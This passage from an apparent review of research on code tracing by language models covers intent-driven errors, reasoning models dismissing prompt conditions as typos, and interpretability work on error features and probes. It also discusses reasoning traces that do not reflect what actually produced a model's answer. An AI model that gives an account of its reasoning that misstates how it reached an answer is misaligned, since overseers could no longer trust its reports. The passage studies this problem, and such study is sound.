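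A model can also get the right answer by recognising what a program is for, as one of Llama 3.2's replies suggests. The function, `numberOfPoints`, counts the whole numbers covered by a list of ranges. For each range, it loops over Python's `range(start, end + 1)` and adds every number to a set, which keeps no duplicates. It then returns the size of the set. The `+ 1` makes the loop include the last number of each range.

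For `[[1, 3], [5, 8]]`, Llama explained that the function counts the points within the ranges, described the loops in general terms, and answered 8 without listing any numbers. The correct answer is 7, because the ranges contain 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Llama could have reached it with the same approach by counting correctly, without examining where `range` stops.

If a bug removes the `+ 1`, the set contains only 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, so the function returns 5. Counting the points in the ranges still gives 7, which is now an intent-driven error.

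The percentages depend on how the experts distinguished sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Four of the models could try again up to five times after being told that an answer was wrong, which reveals the answer to any true-or-false question. GraniteCode first answered `True` for `isAcronym` and then switched to `False`. The study presents the second answer as soundly reasoned, even though GraniteCode's explanation gave the first letters of "an" and "apple" as "an".

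Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also rewrote the programs without changing what they do. Variable names should make no difference to a model that traces literally. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% both before and after they renamed variables to random strings, but it got 83% of the programs right in at least one version, so it did not succeed on the same programs each time. Some of this difference could be chance, since each program had up to two renamed versions.

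### Treating a condition as a mistake

A reasoning-trained model that examines the prompt at length may also treat part of it as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems and puzzles altered so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle resembles the problem in which the number of breeding rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence, but it states that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning-trained model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

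The researchers describe three patterns:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a plain condition and may drift between them.
- **Input distrust.** The model assumes that the prompt contains a typo or a translation error, and ignores the condition. One model did this with a statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

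The scores include only responses whose opening paragraphs showed, as judged by another language model, that the model had understood the conditions. This restriction was meant to separate these patterns from misunderstanding. In most comparisons, reasoning-trained models did worse than their ordinary counterparts. On the puzzles, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 74% to 38% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 80% to 66%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66%, and the reasoning-trained R1 scored 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed.

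Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was more similar to a solution of the original problem or to one of the altered problem. When reasoning-trained models answered wrongly, their later paragraphs resembled the original solution more often than their earlier ones did. Accuracy fell little until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered it on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

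The study contains no code, so applying its findings to buggy programs is a hypothesis. A model that treated `range(1, n)` as a typo and answered 15 would show input distrust, and QwQ-32B similarly tried to explain away a mismatch during its runaway reasoning about a false hint. However, reasoning-trained models rarely reverted in Yang and colleagues' tests, so this can't have happened often when models were told to execute short mutated programs exactly as written. Researchers could test the idea by checking DeepSeek-R1's few reversions on LeetCode for mentions of a suspected typo.

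### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The main limit of all this evidence is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A model could settle on 15 because of the name `sum_to_n`, then write a trace in which the loop also adds 5. A reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood `range`. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this answer-driven rationalization.

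Abdollahi and colleagues assumed that wrong outputs reflect flaws in the written reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing such assumptions by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. In a correct trace of `sum_to_n(5)`, `total` is 6 after the third pass. Suppose a researcher changes that to 7 and lets the model continue:

| Final answer | What it suggests |
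|---|---|
| 11 | The model added 4 to the altered value, so it used the written step. |
| 10 | The model ignored the altered value or corrected it. |
| 15 | The model may have answered from the function's purpose. |

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses a test of this kind and two others. One interrupts the reasoning to check whether the answer is already fixed, and the other checks whether the reasoning mentions a hint that influenced the answer. None of the paper's four benchmarks involves tracing code.

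Models do far worse on long program runs when they don't write out the steps. But a model that gets its answer from a function's purpose doesn't need the intermediate values, so a written trace is least trustworthy when it ends in the result a buggy program was meant to produce. Larger models don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which larger models could give consistent answers while their reasoning remained unstable, so a single trace may show only one of several ways a model reaches the same answer.

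### A feature for errors in code

Some researchers look inside the model instead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler parts called features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here x is the model's activity at one point in the text, b is a constant, and each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. The researchers' dictionaries held between 1 million and 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at once. The researchers could test a feature's effect on the model's output by changing its strength.

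One feature responded to errors in code, including the misspelled variable in this function:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt

add(1, 2)
```

It also responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in ordinary English. Other triggers included division by zero and a call that asked a function to print a message −1 times. Changing its strength changed what Claude predicted:

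| Code | Strength of the feature | Claude's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty `add` | unchanged | an error message saying that `rihgt` is not defined |
| Faulty `add` | −5 times its usual maximum | 3 |
| Faulty `add`, with a prompt for a new line of code | −5 times its usual maximum | the function without the typo |
| Correct `add` | 3 times its usual maximum | an invented error message |

The researchers caused the answer 3, an intent-driven error, by suppressing the feature. Ordinary intent-driven errors might arise in a similar way, when a bug is too subtle to activate such a feature. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it consists of a few examples, the feature never takes negative values on its own, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features also represent errors. They also note that the rewriting of the function depended on details of the prompt. In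 addition, a model can trace code literally without noticing a bug.

Another experiment in the same study shows that a model's explanation can match its answer and still be wrong about the code. The researchers found a feature for functions that add numbers and strengthened it while Claude read a function that multiplies them. For the inputs 1 and 2, Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. Nothing in the explanation indicated that the changed feature had caused the answer.

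### Later studies of internal activity

Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model without reasoning training. Later studies are more systematic but mostly use small open models, and several concern code that a model writes rather than code it traces. For example, Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features linked to correct and incorrect solutions in Gemma 2 2B. One feature flagged 98.5% of the incorrect solutions, but about 30% of the solutions it flagged were correct. Strengthening another feature fixed 4% of the incorrect solutions and broke 15% of the correct ones.

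The closest later evidence on tracing comes from Abdelsalam and colleagues, who tested models on code with comments that contradicted it and also examined the models' internal activity. They used activation patching, which copies a piece of internal activity from one run of a model into another. If copying the activity at a particular word and layer shifts probability from one output to the other, that activity helps determine the answer.

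In the early layers, the activity that mattered was mainly at the changed word or code. In the middle layers, it was at a few points later in the prompt, and in the last layers it was near where the model gives its answer. This shows where the conflicting information travels, but not why the models often follow the comment instead of the code. All four models were small and answered immediately, so the study can't show whether size or reasoning training changes the pattern.

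Other researchers use probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's activity. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to identify a variable's role, such as accumulating a sum, as `total` does in `sum_to_n`. They then edited programs so that a variable no longer played its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. But on the edited version alone, they still predicted the old role 68% to 71% of the time.

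The models' activity therefore reflected the edits, but often not strongly enough to change the probes' classifications. This could be because the models partly kept the familiar reading of the code, or because the probes' thresholds were badly set. Renaming the variable barely affected how well the probes ranked examples, so the probes were not relying mainly on its name.

If a model answers 15 for a buggy `sum_to_n(5)` that actually returns 10, the most useful probe would show whether the model has also worked out 10. Something similar is possible in plain arithmetic, where *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered both the model's answer and the correct one from its internal activity. It has proved much harder with code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes for the final value of a variable in four code models. The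 probes did about as well as picking at random among the values in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. A result of 10 from such a probe would therefore be weak evidence that the model had traced the loop.
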